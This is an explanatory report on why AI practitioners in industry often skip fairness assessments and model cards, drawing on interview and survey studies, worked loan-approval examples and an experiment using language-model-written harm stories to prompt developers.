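# Why AI practitioners skip fairness checks and model documentation, and whether building them into everyday tools helps

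## Fairness checks, model documentation and nudges

Responsible AI is the work of finding and reducing harms from artificial intelligence systems. Two of its most common tasks are fairness assessment, which checks whether a system treats or serves some groups of people worse than others, and documentation, which records what a model is for, what data went into it and how well it works for different groups. Companies have had free software and document templates for both since the late 2010s, but many people who build AI systems still do neither. One proposed remedy is the embedded check, a prompt about fairness or documentation that appears inside a tool the developer already uses. How much it can help depends on why people skip these tasks.

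Practitioners here are people in industry who build, test or manage AI systems, such as data scientists, engineers, designers and product managers. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of practitioners published between 2019 and August 2025. In the early studies, fairness testing was mostly improvised, often by one motivated person or after a public embarrassment. Since about 2023, researchers have found more in-house procedures, more dedicated roles and wider use of software tools and templates, so it would be out of date to describe practitioners as generally ignorant of responsible AI practices. Most of this evidence consists of what practitioners told researchers. Interviews were the most common method, used in 106 of the studies, and only two studies ran controlled experiments.

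### When a check can happen

Building a model roughly involves preparing data, training, evaluation and release, and practitioners can check fairness or document their work at any of these stages. For example, data scientists building a model to decide on loans for a bank can count the applicants from each group while preparing the data, and note which records they removed. During training they can compare candidate models group by group, and before release they can test the finished model on cases that were not used to build it. Data scientists do much of the early work in computational notebooks, interactive documents in which they write and run code step by step.

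Researchers tend to recommend fairness checks throughout development. *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (2025), an interview study, recommends continuous checks from data preparation to the inspection of outputs, with a record of what the team did to the data. *A Gray Literature Study on Fairness Requirements in AI-enabled Software Engineering* (2025), which covers material outside academic journals, found plenty of advice on collecting and preparing data fairly, but concluded that in practice attention still concentrates during or after model development, with early design and governance neglected. Practitioners also told several of the research teams in Deng and colleagues' review that fairness software mainly serves to evaluate a model's predictions and gives little help with earlier steps such as exploring data or choosing features.

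Timing probably also affects how hard a problem is to fix. If the bank's team discovers in the first week that the data contain hardly anyone from one group, it has time to look for more data, whereas discovering this two days before launch would put the launch at risk.

### Disaggregated evaluation

Developers usually judge a model by one number over a whole test set, which can hide poor performance for some groups. Disaggregated evaluation measures performance separately for each group. *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (Barocas, Guo and colleagues, 2021) gives an extreme example in which 90 of 100 test cases belong to group A and 10 to group B. A system that is right about everyone in A and wrong about everyone in B still scores 90%.

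The bank's model makes a less extreme example. Take 1,000 applicants who are all creditworthy, meaning that they would repay.

| | Creditworthy applicants | Approvals | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 800 | 720 | 90% |
| Group B | 200 | 140 | 70% |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 860 | 86% |

The overall rate of 86% is close to group A's rate because A supplies four fifths of the applicants. The model rejects three in ten good applicants from group B, compared with one in ten from group A. This difference of 20 percentage points is called the equal opportunity gap, which measures how much the share of deserving cases that the model correctly accepts differs between groups.

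Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed the underlying criterion, with lending as an illustration: people who pay back their loans should have had an equal chance of getting one. Write Y = 1 for an applicant who would repay and Ŷ = 1 for an approval. Let A now stand for the protected attribute, a characteristic such as race or gender on which the law generally forbids basing certain decisions. Equal opportunity holds when

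Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = 1) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = 1).

The condition covers only people who would repay. A stricter version, equalized odds, also requires equal rates of mistaken approval among those who would default. A third criterion, demographic parity, requires equal approval rates regardless of who would repay. Hardt and colleagues reject it, partly because a bank could meet it by approving qualified people in one group and unqualified people in the other, as long as the approval rates matched. A developer checking fairness therefore has to choose which criterion to test, because a model can meet one and fail another.

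Deleting the protected attribute from the data doesn't make a model fair, because other features often carry the same information. A postal code, for example, may reveal a good deal about race, which makes it a proxy variable. Without the attribute, the developer also can't calculate the gap. Deng and colleagues note that practitioners in finance face constraints on collecting and using demographic data, so the attribute may be missing from the start. A real bank also never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, so it would have to estimate the column of creditworthy applicants in the table above.

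Once the bank has all the numbers, it can check whether the gap could be due to chance. With 200 applicants in group B, a standard 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about 13 to 27 points, so chance is a poor explanation. With only 20 applicants in group B and 14 approvals, the approval rate would still be 70%, but the interval would run from roughly zero to 40 points.

A gap that chance can't explain may still have more than one cause. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) deals with comparisons that mislead because the groups differ in other respects. In an invented breakdown of the loan figures, the model approves every creditworthy applicant with a long credit history and 60% of those with a short one, whichever group they belong to. Group A has 600 creditworthy applicants with long histories and 200 with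 short ones, which gives 600 + 120 = 720 approvals. Group B has 50 and 150, which gives 50 + 90 = 140. The whole 20-point gap comes from the mix of credit histories, and reweighting the two groups to have the same mix would remove it.

Although the disparity vanishes in the breakdown, it may still be unfair. Good applicants from group B are still denied loans at three times the rate of those from group A, and length of credit history may itself be a proxy variable. But the breakdown does change the repair, which now seems to be finding better evidence about people with short histories. Hardt and colleagues proved that situations calling for different intuitive judgements of fairness can produce identical statistics on outcomes, predictions and group membership, so no test that uses only those three can tell them apart. Barocas and colleagues usefully distinguish exploratory evaluations, which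 turn up possible disparities, from confirmatory ones, which have to account for every other factor that affects performance. They regard most of the famous examples as exploratory. A quick check inside a developer's tool will nearly always be exploratory too.

The arithmetic of a fairness check is easy to automate. Software libraries called fairness toolkits, such as Fairlearn, AI Fairness 360 and Aequitas, compute fairness measures or reduce disparities, but someone still has to choose which groups to compare and which measure to use.

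### The model card

A result that stays in one data scientist's notebook is of little use to the next team that works with the model. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed a standard place for such results, a one- or two-page document called a model card that accompanies a released model and has nine suggested sections.

| Section | What the developer records, and what it is for |
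|---|---|
| Model details | Who built the model, when, which version and type it is, its licence and a contact address. Readers can spot conflicts of interest and match known bugs to versions. |
| Intended use | The uses and users the developer had in mind, and uses that are out of scope. Mitchell and colleagues took the idea from warning labels on food and toys. |
| Factors | The groups, instruments (such as cameras) and environments across which performance may vary, which of them the developer tested, and the reason for leaving any out. |
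| Metrics | The performance measures, the cut-off for a positive decision and the method for estimating uncertainty, with reasons for each choice. |
| Evaluation data | The test datasets, why the developer chose them and how the team processed them, so that others can judge or repeat the test. |
| Training data | The same information about the data the model learned from. Where that is confidential, at least the distribution over groups, as a clue to biases the model may have absorbed. |
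| Quantitative analyses | The disaggregated results, for each factor alone and for combinations of factors, with confidence intervals where possible. |
| Ethical considerations | Sensitive data, effects on health or safety, foreseeable harms and who would suffer them, and steps the team took to reduce them. |
| Caveats and recommendations | Whatever remains: groups missing from the test data, further tests worth running, advice to users. |

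The loan gap would go under quantitative analyses. In Mitchell and colleagues' terms, it is a difference in false negative rates, since 10% of good applicants are refused in group A and 30% in group B. They call equal false negative rates across groups "equal opportunity".

Their request for combinations of factors has a legal history. In 1976, Emma DeGraffenreid and others lost a lawsuit accusing General Motors of discriminating against Black women. The judges reasoned that the company hired many women as secretaries and many Black people in its factories. But the secretaries were all white and the Black factory workers were all men, so the separate totals by sex and race looked reassuring even though there were no jobs for Black women.

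Mitchell and colleagues filled in a model card for a model that detects smiles in photographs. Among older men, an unusually large share of the "smiling" verdicts were wrong, and the model missed a larger share of smiles in men overall than in women. They also noted on the card that the test data had no labels for race or skin type, although earlier work had reported that errors varied with both. This disclosure is arguably as useful to a buyer as the error rates, and the developers didn't have to measure anything to make it.

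A model card's accuracy depends on its author's honesty, and Mitchell and colleagues thought it unlikely, at least in the near term, that standardisation could prevent misleading cards. The benefits go largely to people other than the author, namely prospective users, policymakers and the individuals whom the model affects. Mitchell and colleagues hoped that publishers would want cards because better-informed users could then compare models, but this is a weak incentive for the engineer who has to fill one in. Bhat, Coursey and colleagues (2023), in *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation*, found a wide gap between the model card proposal and the cards that developers actually publish. In response, they built a notebook tool to nudge data scientists into filling them in.

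### What counts as a nudge

The term "nudge" comes from *Nudge*, by the economist Thaler and the legal scholar Sunstein (2008). The book begins with a school cafeteria, where whoever lays out the food has to put something at eye level, and the layout influences what the children take. They call the way a decision is arranged its choice architecture. A nudge is any feature of that architecture that changes behaviour predictably "without forbidding any options or significantly changing their economic incentives". It must also be "easy and cheap to avoid". Putting fruit at eye level fits this definition, but banning junk food doesn't because it forbids an option.

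Thaler and Sunstein sharpen the definition by imagining Econs, the perfectly rational agents of economics textbooks. A nudge affects humans but not Econs. A tax on sweets would change what Econs buy, but the order of dishes on a counter would not. They concede in a footnote that the line is a little blurry, since choosing sweets takes slightly more mental effort when they are put somewhere obscure. They count such a measure as a nudge only if the extra effort is small.

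Suppose the bank wants its data scientists to run the group comparison on every lending model. A message beside the accuracy score that offers the comparison in one click is a nudge. A rule that blocks release until somebody attaches the results is a mandate. *A Design Space of Behavior Change Interventions for Responsible Data Science* (Dong, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) lists both kinds of measure, from pop-up messages about bias to mandatory reviews before deployment. Counting fairness work towards promotion is a reward, and a course on choosing between equal opportunity and demographic parity is training. A small change in settings can move the same software from one category to another. For example, a reminder is no longer a nudge if nobody can dismiss it.

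### Capability, opportunity and motivation

Psychologists who study behaviour change have a simple scheme for matching these measures to a given problem. *The behaviour change wheel* (Michie, van Stralen and West, 2011) compares 19 existing frameworks and builds a new one around the COM-B model, in which behaviour (B) needs capability, opportunity and motivation. The model draws partly on a 1991 meeting of behavioural theorists and partly on the criminal law principle that a prosecutor must show means, opportunity and motive.

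Capability is a person's physical and psychological capacity for a behaviour, including knowledge and skills. Opportunity covers everything outside the person that makes the behaviour possible or prompts it. Motivation includes habits and emotional reactions as well as conscious goals. Dong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Behavior Change Interventions for Responsible Data Science*, apply these terms to data scientists. Capability means understanding fairness concepts well enough to apply them, opportunity means having the tools and resources to do so, and motivation means having some drive, internal or external, to put fairness ahead of competing demands. They place tools inside the workflow under opportunity and call motivation the hardest of the three to address.

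One of Michie and colleagues' own examples closely resembles the developer's situation. General practitioners often fail to advise their patients to stop smoking, although they know how to give the advice and broadly believe in it. They lack time, a cue at the right moment, and any reward for speaking up or penalty for staying silent. Michie and colleagues classify an on-screen prompt to ask about smoking as a change to the doctor's environment, separate from training and incentives. The prompt supplies the cue but does not lengthen the consultation or change the doctor's incentives.

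Doctors already know what to say to a smoker, but a data scientist may not know which fairness measure suits a loan model, so capability can be missing too. Fairness checks can also create more work, because a data scientist who finds a 20-point gap still has to address it, while a doctor is done after a minute or two of advice.

### Friction and incentive

Practitioners in the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed named four things that could win more support for responsible AI at work: making it less work, long-term profit and reputation, demand from customers and users, and regulation. The first concerns adoption friction, meaning the time, learning, tool switching and remembering that a practice requires before it produces any benefit. The other three concern incentives, the rewards and penalties for doing or skipping the work, such as promotion, budget, legal risk or delay.

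A small calculation with invented numbers separates the two. Let c be the effort of running a check, q the chance that it finds a problem, and f the work of fixing the problem. For a developer who would fix whatever turned up, the expected cost of checking is

c + q × f.

If a separate fairness toolkit takes 8 hours to learn, install and run (c), the chance of finding a problem is 0.3 (q), and a fix takes 40 hours (f), the expected time is 8 + 0.3 × 40 = 20 hours. If the same check is built into the notebook and takes 15 minutes, the expected time falls to 0.25 + 12 = 12.25 hours. Embedding the check removes nearly all of c but doesn't change q × f, the expected time spent on fixes.

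The saving is always 7.75 hours, so it is proportionally smallest when problems are most likely. At q = 0.05, the expected time drops from 10 hours to 2.25, a fall of more than three quarters. At q = 0.8, it drops from 40 hours to 32.25, less than a fifth. Data scientists who already suspect that their model is unfair have the most reason to avoid checking, and a quicker check does little to change that.

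Whether a developer runs the check also depends on what they get in return. In the first example, the check takes 20 hours of effort with the separate toolkit and 12.25 with the embedded tool. A developer who cares enough about fair lending, or about the bank's good opinion, to spend 25 hours on the check runs it either way. A second, who would spend 15 hours, runs it only with the embedded tool. A third, who would spend 5, skips it either way. If the bank then offers a reward worth 10 hours of effort, the third developer would spend 15 hours, which is enough for the embedded check but not for the separate toolkit. This developer therefore needs both the reward and the embedded tool to run the check.

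The formula is crude. A good tool might also lower f by showing where a disparity comes from. *FairLint-DL* (2026), for example, presents a fairness checker for the code editor that its developers describe as a "low-friction step". Its stated aims include locating and explaining bias so that the programmer can act on it. A bad tool might raise q by sounding false alarms. Also, the person who runs the check does not always do the repair.

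The formula also assumes that the developer means to fix any gap the check finds, and not everyone does. A developer who runs the check, glances at the gap and does nothing about it spends only c, which the embedded tool has cut to 15 minutes. This is checkbox compliance, which means completing a required check for the record without examining or acting on the results. If the bank counts only completed checks, its records will be the same for this developer as for one who spent a week closing the gap.

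## What organisations reward, from interviews and surveys

Employers largely determine what a developer gains or loses by running a fairness check. Managers decide what counts in a performance review, how many hours a team may spend on testing and whether to delay a launch to fix a problem.

Deng and colleagues' review of 161 studies is the largest collection of evidence on these decisions. They began with 45 papers they already knew, searched databases in computer science and other fields, and followed citations in both directions until they found nothing new. They kept only peer-reviewed research on industry practitioners, which ruled out papers that present a tool without studying anyone who might use it. The 106 papers that used interviews had an average of 27 participants. Surveys were used in 28 papers and workshops in 26, with some overlap. Only three papers used contextual inquiry,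 in which researchers watch people at work and question them as they go.

More than 120 of the papers mention that companies give responsible AI a lower priority than other AI development, a complaint that appears from the earliest studies through those of 2025. More than 120 also report that practitioners lack the expertise or training for the work, so at least 81 papers must report both problems. These counts can't show which problem stops more fairness checks. A paper whose participants mentioned a shortage of time in passing also counts as much as one mainly about it.

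The participants aren't a random sample either. People who agree to spend an hour talking about fairness probably care more about it than their colleagues do, and researchers can rarely check their accounts against what happened at the company. Most participants work in the West. Deng and colleagues give conflicting figures for the share of studies with participants in the United States, about 80% and 38%, but only nine papers include anyone from Asia. Most of the studies also concern predictive models, like the bank's, rather than generative AI.

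### What managers measure

For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2021) interviewed 26 people involved in responsible AI work at 19 organisations in late 2019. The interviewees most commonly said their employers measured them on delivering work that brings in revenue. Product teams tracked figures such as clicks, new users and lost customers, and the interviewees struggled to express their own results in those terms. One interviewee said many volunteers on the responsible AI team couldn't work out how to fit their work there into their performance reviews.

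Fairness work can improve the measure an organisation rewards without staff having any particular reason to do it. Suppose the bank rewards its data scientists for the overall share of creditworthy applicants that the model approves, currently 86%. Raising group B's approval rate from 70% to 90% would close the gap with group A and lift the overall rate to 90%. Raising group A's rate from 90% to 95% would lift the overall rate by the same amount but widen the gap to 25 points. The bank would reward both improvements equally, and the second may well be easier because the data contain four times as many people from group A.

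*Fairness-in-the-Workflow* (Yan, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews from 2022 with 11 people who build recommender systems, the software that chooses which posts, videos or products each user sees. They worked at seven technology companies, each with more than a billion customers. Every company had a fairness team, but all 11 interviewees spent 10% or less of their time on fairness. Most were neutral about having more time for it. One wanted more but thought the allocation made sense, because the organisation gained more from work on its "important" metrics.

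Ten per cent of a 40-hour week is four hours, so the 40-hour repair in the loan example would take ten weeks, even if the check that led to it was quick.

More than 20 AI leaders and executives interviewed for MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Three Obstacles Slowing Responsible AI* gave similar accounts, saying that most companies still assessed AI practitioners on speed, accuracy and delivery. "We're rewarded for shipping the model," one practitioner said. A Nordic energy company had tried to change this by adding "impact awareness" to its data teams' performance reviews, so that data scientists got credit for taking part in fairness audits or raising ethical trade-offs. Its vice president of data said this signalled what the company values. The article gives no figures on whether people then ran more audits or fixed more models.

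### Budgets, deadlines and late findings

Madaio and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing the Fairness of AI Systems*, worked with 33 practitioners on ten teams at three companies. In workshops, teams worked through the design of a disaggregated evaluation, choosing performance measures, groups to compare and data. One participant said that any extra testing would need new data or new labels, and the team had no budget for either. The same person described pressure to release the product in many languages and regions at once, and tension over anything that slowed the release.

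Data on demographic groups were especially hard to get, partly because of the companies' own privacy rules. Several teams considered asking fellow employees to volunteer their demographic information. One participant pointed out that such data would come only from people who type and talk like the system's builders. An evaluation based on it would be easy to run but would probably miss the people the system serves worst.

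In the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, practitioners often had to fit fairness work into the product team's schedule, which left time for only a superficial evaluation. Leadership frequently resisted proposals for work that would cost money or delay a launch. Wang, Datta and Dickerson (2024), in *Strategies for Increasing Corporate Responsible AI Prioritization*, cite similar findings from a 2023 study of technology companies by Ali and colleagues. Ali and colleagues identified three main barriers: product launches override other concerns, ethics is difficult to quantify, and frequent reorganisations cause teams to lose what they have learned.

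In Yan and colleagues' study of people who built recommender systems, the fairness team usually joined only after a model had gone into testing with real users. By then the builders were mostly concerned with keeping the system running. Most could choose whether to act on the fairness team's feedback. One said that a request to remove a single feature would normally go through, but anything that took a lot of work would need a broader discussion.

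The same interviewees had a very different relationship with their legal teams. Lawyers got involved at the start, while the builders were still requesting data, and their refusals were final. The engineers overwhelmingly spoke well of the lawyers and found their instructions clear, and some wanted similar guidelines for fairness. The study interviewed only 11 people, so it can't establish how common this is, but it suggests that engineers can accept a firm constraint when it comes early and they know what it requires.

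In the earlier formula, f covered only the hours spent on a repair. A developer who finds a problem late also has to consider the disruption of delaying a launch, which may be a bigger burden than the repair itself. Someone with the authority to postpone the launch would have to agree.

### Owners and volunteers

Fairness work often has no clear owner. When one of Rakova and colleagues' interviewees raised algorithmic fairness at work, the response was "Whose job is this?" Of the 26 interviewees, 14 worked alone on responsible AI and 11 did so in their own time. In several cases, a company set up a full-time team only after volunteers had investigated possible bias in models being prepared for release. Some of these volunteers risked their careers to do it.

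A few interviewees described stress from the work, and some had left their organisations by October 2020. Rakova and colleagues didn't compare them with other staff, so the departures may have had other causes. But later studies in Deng and colleagues' review link burnout to understaffing, which forces practitioners to go beyond their formal roles to keep the work going. Rakova and colleagues also recruited people who already worked on responsible AI, partly through referrals from one another, so we can't infer from the 11 volunteers how many ordinary engineers would do fairness checks in their own time.

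When everyone shares responsibility for fairness work, in practice no one may be responsible for it. An executive at a financial company told MIT Sloan Management Review that the company had no structured way to fix biases in its historical data and that nobody was really accountable for doing so. Another financial company had dealt with this kind of problem by appointing an ethics lead for each project to identify risks early and take them to someone who could act. With a prompt built into a notebook, part of the responsibility falls by default to whoever has the notebook open, and that person may have no say over the data or the launch date.

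### Which groups get attention

The people harmed by a company's system are often not its customers. One team in the study by Madaio and colleagues was building a fraud detection system for customers that ran money transfer platforms. Government auditors had an interest in strict detection, and people making honest transfers had an interest in not being flagged. The team's technical manager said that the customer defined the best metric. The team had brought some of these parties together to agree on how to measure overall performance, but had never included the people whose transactions might be wrongly flagged.

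Business priorities also influenced which groups teams compared. Several teams favoured groups they already had data on, or whose problems looked easy to fix. One participant mentioned speakers of British English, whose problems the team could fix quickly, although a language system is more likely to harm other groups. Participants also considered how a failure would look in a newspaper headline.

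Almost every team said that its organisation ranked markets in tiers and released products in the most valuable ones first. A product manager worried that speakers of a third-tier language would fall further behind if they had to wait two years longer for a tool that makes people more productive. A fairness toolkit can't correct a list of groups that leaves out the people most at risk.

Madaio and colleagues had asked the teams to discuss fairness, so these discussions were probably more careful than those most products receive. There was also little agreement among the participants. They saw many of the problems themselves, and several wanted the company to give every team a list of groups to consider, which would be mandatory.

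### Smaller companies

Startups face the same pressures with less money and fewer people. Deng and colleagues describe a 2021 study in which Crockett and colleagues found that people at small businesses and startups recognised that checking their models for bias was important. But the need to survive and the pace of development left them little capacity to do it, and they had no dedicated team to help.

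Small size can also strengthen the incentive. A participant from a hiring company with fewer than 100 employees told Wang and colleagues that the company would have no customers or profits without the trust of underserved communities and of small firms that couldn't afford biased systems. Buyers of hiring services have reason to fear discrimination claims, so a startup selling photo filters may face no such pressure.

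### What has changed since 2019

*Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems* (Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) was the first systematic study of what commercial product teams needed to build fairer systems. It drew on 35 interviews and a survey of 267 practitioners. Oldfield and colleagues compared their 2024 survey with this study and found that a larger share of their respondents called fairness an important concern, though the samples and designs differed. Vaast made a more direct comparison by returning in 2023 to the same 26 practitioners interviewed in 2020, who perceived a broad shift towards taking AI ethics seriously. Both comparisons are about attitudes, which can change without anyone running more tests.

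Deng and colleagues also found that the newer dedicated roles include engineers, designers and policy analysts. Smith and colleagues found that many fairness specialists had built dedicated testing pipelines at their companies. Voria and colleagues reported that some developers had made fairness testing a habit, especially where the employer supported learning about fairness toolkits. Some teams now consider possible bias while still deciding what the model should predict.

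The change that affects incentives most directly is that some companies now count good documentation for continuous model evaluation towards practitioners' key performance indicators, the targets managers use to judge staff. Before 2023, people who documented their models for responsible AI purposes usually did so on their own initiative and with little reward. Deng and colleagues cite only two studies for this change, which is too little evidence to assume that it is common.

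Some of the apparent progress may come from a change in who takes part in research. Once companies employ fairness specialists, researchers can interview them, and specialists will naturally describe more procedures than the general engineers in early studies did. Findings can also be older than their publication dates suggest. The study of recommender systems, published in 2025, used interviews from 2022, before most of the reported improvement.

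Staffing for responsible AI has improved less than job titles suggest. Practitioners in studies from 2024 and 2025 still reported large gaps between staffing for responsible AI and for ordinary model development. Participants in a 2025 study by Smith and colleagues blamed unreasonable deadlines for shallow evaluations. Junior and mid-level practitioners interviewed for *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* said management was little involved in fairness, and many projects had no formal technique for ensuring it.

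Generative AI drew attention to responsible AI without necessarily making it a higher priority. One participant told Wang and colleagues in 2023 that more people now saw why it mattered, but that the push for new products had gained even more momentum.

### How far companies say they have got

Surveys of executives cover far more companies than interviews can, but mostly large ones. The consultancy BCG (2022) and MIT Sloan Management Review surveyed 1,093 executives at organisations with annual revenues above $100 million. Of these, 52% said they had a responsible AI programme, and 79% of those called it limited in scale and scope. So at most about 11% of all respondents had a programme that wasn't limited.

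Later surveys also found that many companies had started responsible AI work but few had complete programmes. *Doing versus Saying* (Bughin, 2024) surveyed more than 1,000 senior executives at large global firms and found that only a small minority of firms had put responsible AI practices into extensive use. Network Readiness Index's *Translating AI Principles Into Industry Practice* describes a sample of more than 1,500 companies in 10 countries. Around 80% had launched "some form of trustworthy AI", which could include very modest efforts. On average they used four of ten listed practices, and 2% used all ten.

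Reuel, Connolly and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible AI in the Global Context*, tried to measure plans and execution separately. In February and March 2024, they surveyed 1,000 senior executives at companies with annual revenues of roughly $500 million or more. They rated companies on organisational maturity, which included governance, training and leadership support, and on operational maturity, which included concrete measures such as bias mitigation. Nine percent of companies reached the top level on the organisational scale, compared with 0.8% on the operational scale. No company reached the top level on both.

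Reuel and colleagues interpret this as a gap between planning and doing. That's plausible, but their scoring exaggerates the gap. On the organisational scale, companies earned 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 points for each item, depending on their progress. On the operational scale, a measure earned 100 points if it was fully in operation and 0 otherwise. A company halfway through introducing every measure would score about 50 on the first scale and 0 on the second.

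Non-discrimination and fairness ranked low, with only 29% of the executives naming it as a relevant risk, compared with 51% for privacy and data governance. Respondents answered questions about countermeasures only for the risks they had selected, so a company that overlooked fairness could get a high operational score without having any fairness measures.

The executives also gave a more positive account than practitioners do. Nearly half saw responsible AI as a strategic tool for revenue growth, and only 13.4% said it slowed innovation and time to market. Practitioners describe resistance whenever the work threatens a launch. The two groups may have different things in mind, since an executive can value a programme as a whole while a product manager overrules one of its findings. Executives also have an interest in sounding responsible, even in an anonymous survey. Reuel and colleagues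 focused on companies that had identified AI risks or expected regulation within five years, so their sample should be more conscientious than businesses in general.

More recent surveys don't suggest a dramatic change. EY (2025), another consultancy, found that most firms had responsible AI principles but on average had strong controls in only three of nine areas. The AI Company Data Initiative's *Responsible AI in Practice* (2026), which covers almost 3,000 companies, describes disclosure and governance as still "uneven" and finds many companies experimenting with AI faster than they formalise accountability. Each survey used its own questions and sample, so the percentages can't be compared to show a trend. Consultancies also sell services to close the gaps such surveys find, and four of the seven authors on Reuel's team work for one, Accenture.

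### Four ways to win support

Practitioners didn't rank the four motivators (less effort, long-term profit and reputation, customer demand, and regulation), and Deng and colleagues' review doesn't measure how well each one works.

Many researchers recommend reducing the effort of fairness checks by fitting tools into existing routines and explaining within the tool what each fairness measure captures and when to use it. One data scientist at a financial institution told MIT Sloan Management Review that their team doesn't use an open-source fairness toolkit because it wasn't integrated into their workflow and came with no guidance on when to use it. The team might well have used a toolkit that offered both.

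Arguments that appeal to profit usually concern reputation. All 16 participants in the study by Wang and colleagues named fear of bad press as a major motivation, and six said it was useful to have a list of other companies' failures ready. Good press had little effect. But the same fear led one company to keep its responsible AI work hidden, because anything it announced might attract criticism. Earlier research cited by Yan and colleagues found that companies may avoid fairness assessments where the law doesn't require them, since a recorded problem could add to their legal liability. Making checks faster doesn't address that worry and may increase it by producing more records.

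The main objection to profit arguments is that companies will do only what they need to protect their reputation. Deng and colleagues cite research by Metcalf and colleagues and by Mittal and colleagues on organisations that adopted fairness or transparency tools largely for public relations, without addressing the underlying harms. Many practitioners agreed that profit arguments tended to produce surface compliance. Bughin's findings partly support this objection, since social pressure was associated more with designing responsible AI policies than with carrying them out, but competitive pressure was associated more with carrying them out. Commercial motives may therefore work better when a company could lose business to a rival than when it only wants to look good.

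Customer demand is a more specific commercial motive. In two of the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, work on explaining models' decisions gained support once customers were visibly asking for it. But organisations respond most to demand from whoever pays. In the fraud example, the customers were the transfer platforms, not the people wrongly flagged. Customer demand would protect those people only if the platforms had reason to care about them, perhaps because honest users would leave.

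Practitioners often invoke regulation because it makes an ethical preference a requirement for doing business. The prospect of a law can lead companies to write policies and hire staff before anyone enforces it. This works best at companies with established legal departments, which fits the respect that recommender-system builders had for their lawyers.

However, legal pressure doesn't guarantee resources. In finance, human resources and healthcare, where privacy and anti-discrimination laws already apply, Deng and colleagues found that organisations often formally required fairness testing but rarely provided systematic support or people with the right expertise. Reuel and colleagues found that companies with more regulatory exposure had lower maturity scores. Companies in riskier businesses may attract more rules and have harder problems to solve, so this doesn't mean that regulation lowered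 their scores.

Deng and colleagues draw on the legal scholar Edelman's work on how American companies responded to anti-discrimination law. Companies set up professional personnel procedures, and courts came to treat these as evidence of good faith even where the underlying practices hadn't changed. A completed fairness check could be treated the same way. Deng and colleagues therefore suggest that regulators ask companies to justify their trade-offs and show how they acted on the risks they found, instead of asking for more reports.

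## Why individual developers leave the check undone

Developers who share an employer, a manager and a deadline still differ in whether they check their models for unfair outcomes, so incentives can't fully explain why some skip the check. Some think fairness has nothing to do with their model. Others don't know what to measure, can't tell when the work would be finished, leave it to a colleague, or expect nobody to act on what they find. A reminder inside a coding notebook would help with some of these problems much more than others.

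### The belief that fairness doesn't apply

Studies of responsible AI (RAI) tend to attract people who already care about it. In *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*, Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025) instead studied "non-champions", practitioners who have neither a formal role in RAI nor any prior motivation to pursue it.

The researchers started at one technology company, where they spent about 22 hours in 2023 observing meetings and working sessions. The company's governance team had written templates with step-by-step instructions, coached the data scientists, and followed up on their progress. The data scientists still did the minimum. In the project meetings to which the governance team was invited, responsible AI came up once, in passing. One data scientist filled in the part of a design template that traced her data sources, which she needed for her own work, but skipped the sections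 on fairness and validation. Another team completed its assessment templates after the fact, only to show clients that it had complied. When the researchers asked about possible concerns, one data scientist immediately answered, "there are no responsible AI concerns for this project".

Nahar and colleagues suspect that news coverage encourages this belief by presenting fairness as mainly a matter of race and gender. A developer whose model uses neither may conclude that there is nothing to check, and so miss privacy or safety problems, or bias against other groups. This is a conjecture based on a single company, and the researchers saw little of the data scientists' day-to-day work. But the developers there already had plenty of guidance, which counts against the idea that developers only need more of it.

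### Stories about the developer's own system

Nahar and colleagues then tried to change the belief with "sticky stories", short invented accounts of a severe and unexpected harm that the developer's own system might cause. In their opening example, a company's maintenance software learns that hardly anyone uses the accessible lift and keeps postponing its repairs, until the lift breaks down while the one employee who depends on it is inside.

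To produce the stories, a developer describes the system and its purpose. A language model lists people the system could affect, including some the developer would probably overlook, and writes a story for each combination of person and type of harm. It then rewrites the stories to make them less predictable. The software groups similar stories and samples from the smallest groups, which are the most likely to contain something unusual. Finally, the model adds concrete detail and picks the two most severe stories.

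For comparison, the researchers used a single plain prompt to get harm stories from the same language model. A model acting as judge rated 78% of the sticky stories surprising, compared with 35% of the plain ones, and 99% severe, against 68%. The sticky stories did slightly worse on relevance (89% against 98%) because some were too dramatic to relate to.

The main experiment had 29 participants. The researchers advertised it as a study of how people evaluate machine learning in general and screened out applicants with a strong interest in responsible AI, although five champions still took part. Each participant worked through two fairness sections of Microsoft's impact assessment template for a project of their own, listing possible harms and ways to reduce them. They completed the first section without stories and the second with either plain or sticky stories, assigned at random.

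| Average per participant | Plain stories | Sticky stories |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes on first section (no stories) | 7.5 | 5.4 |
| Minutes on second section (with stories) | 8.3 | 16.6 |
| Harms listed in first section | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Harms listed in second section | 1.3 | 2.3 |
| New categories of harm in second section | 0.3 | 1.4 |
| New subcategories of harm in second section | 0.5 | 1.9 |

People with sticky stories spent twice as long on the second section as people with plain ones, and named more than four times as many new categories of harm. They spent some of the extra time reading, since participants could ask for up to three more stories. One who did spent 31 minutes on five stories. The number of categories also doesn't measure how likely the harms were. But fifteen people with sticky stories expressed surprise or enthusiasm, compared with two with plain ones, and only people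 with plain stories skimmed them or tried to copy them in as their answers.

One participant who worked on code generation initially rejected the whole subject, saying that racial bias in predicting reoffending "has nothing to do with code generation". The participant spent two minutes on the first section and listed no harms. After reading the stories, they called one of them very implausible but agreed that a model could fit English too closely and work less well on code written by speakers of other languages.

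Because everyone did the section without stories first, the experiment can't separate the effect of having any story from the effect of practice. The comparison between plain and sticky stories doesn't have this problem. The champions engaged with the task whichever stories they got, though five people are too few for a firm conclusion.

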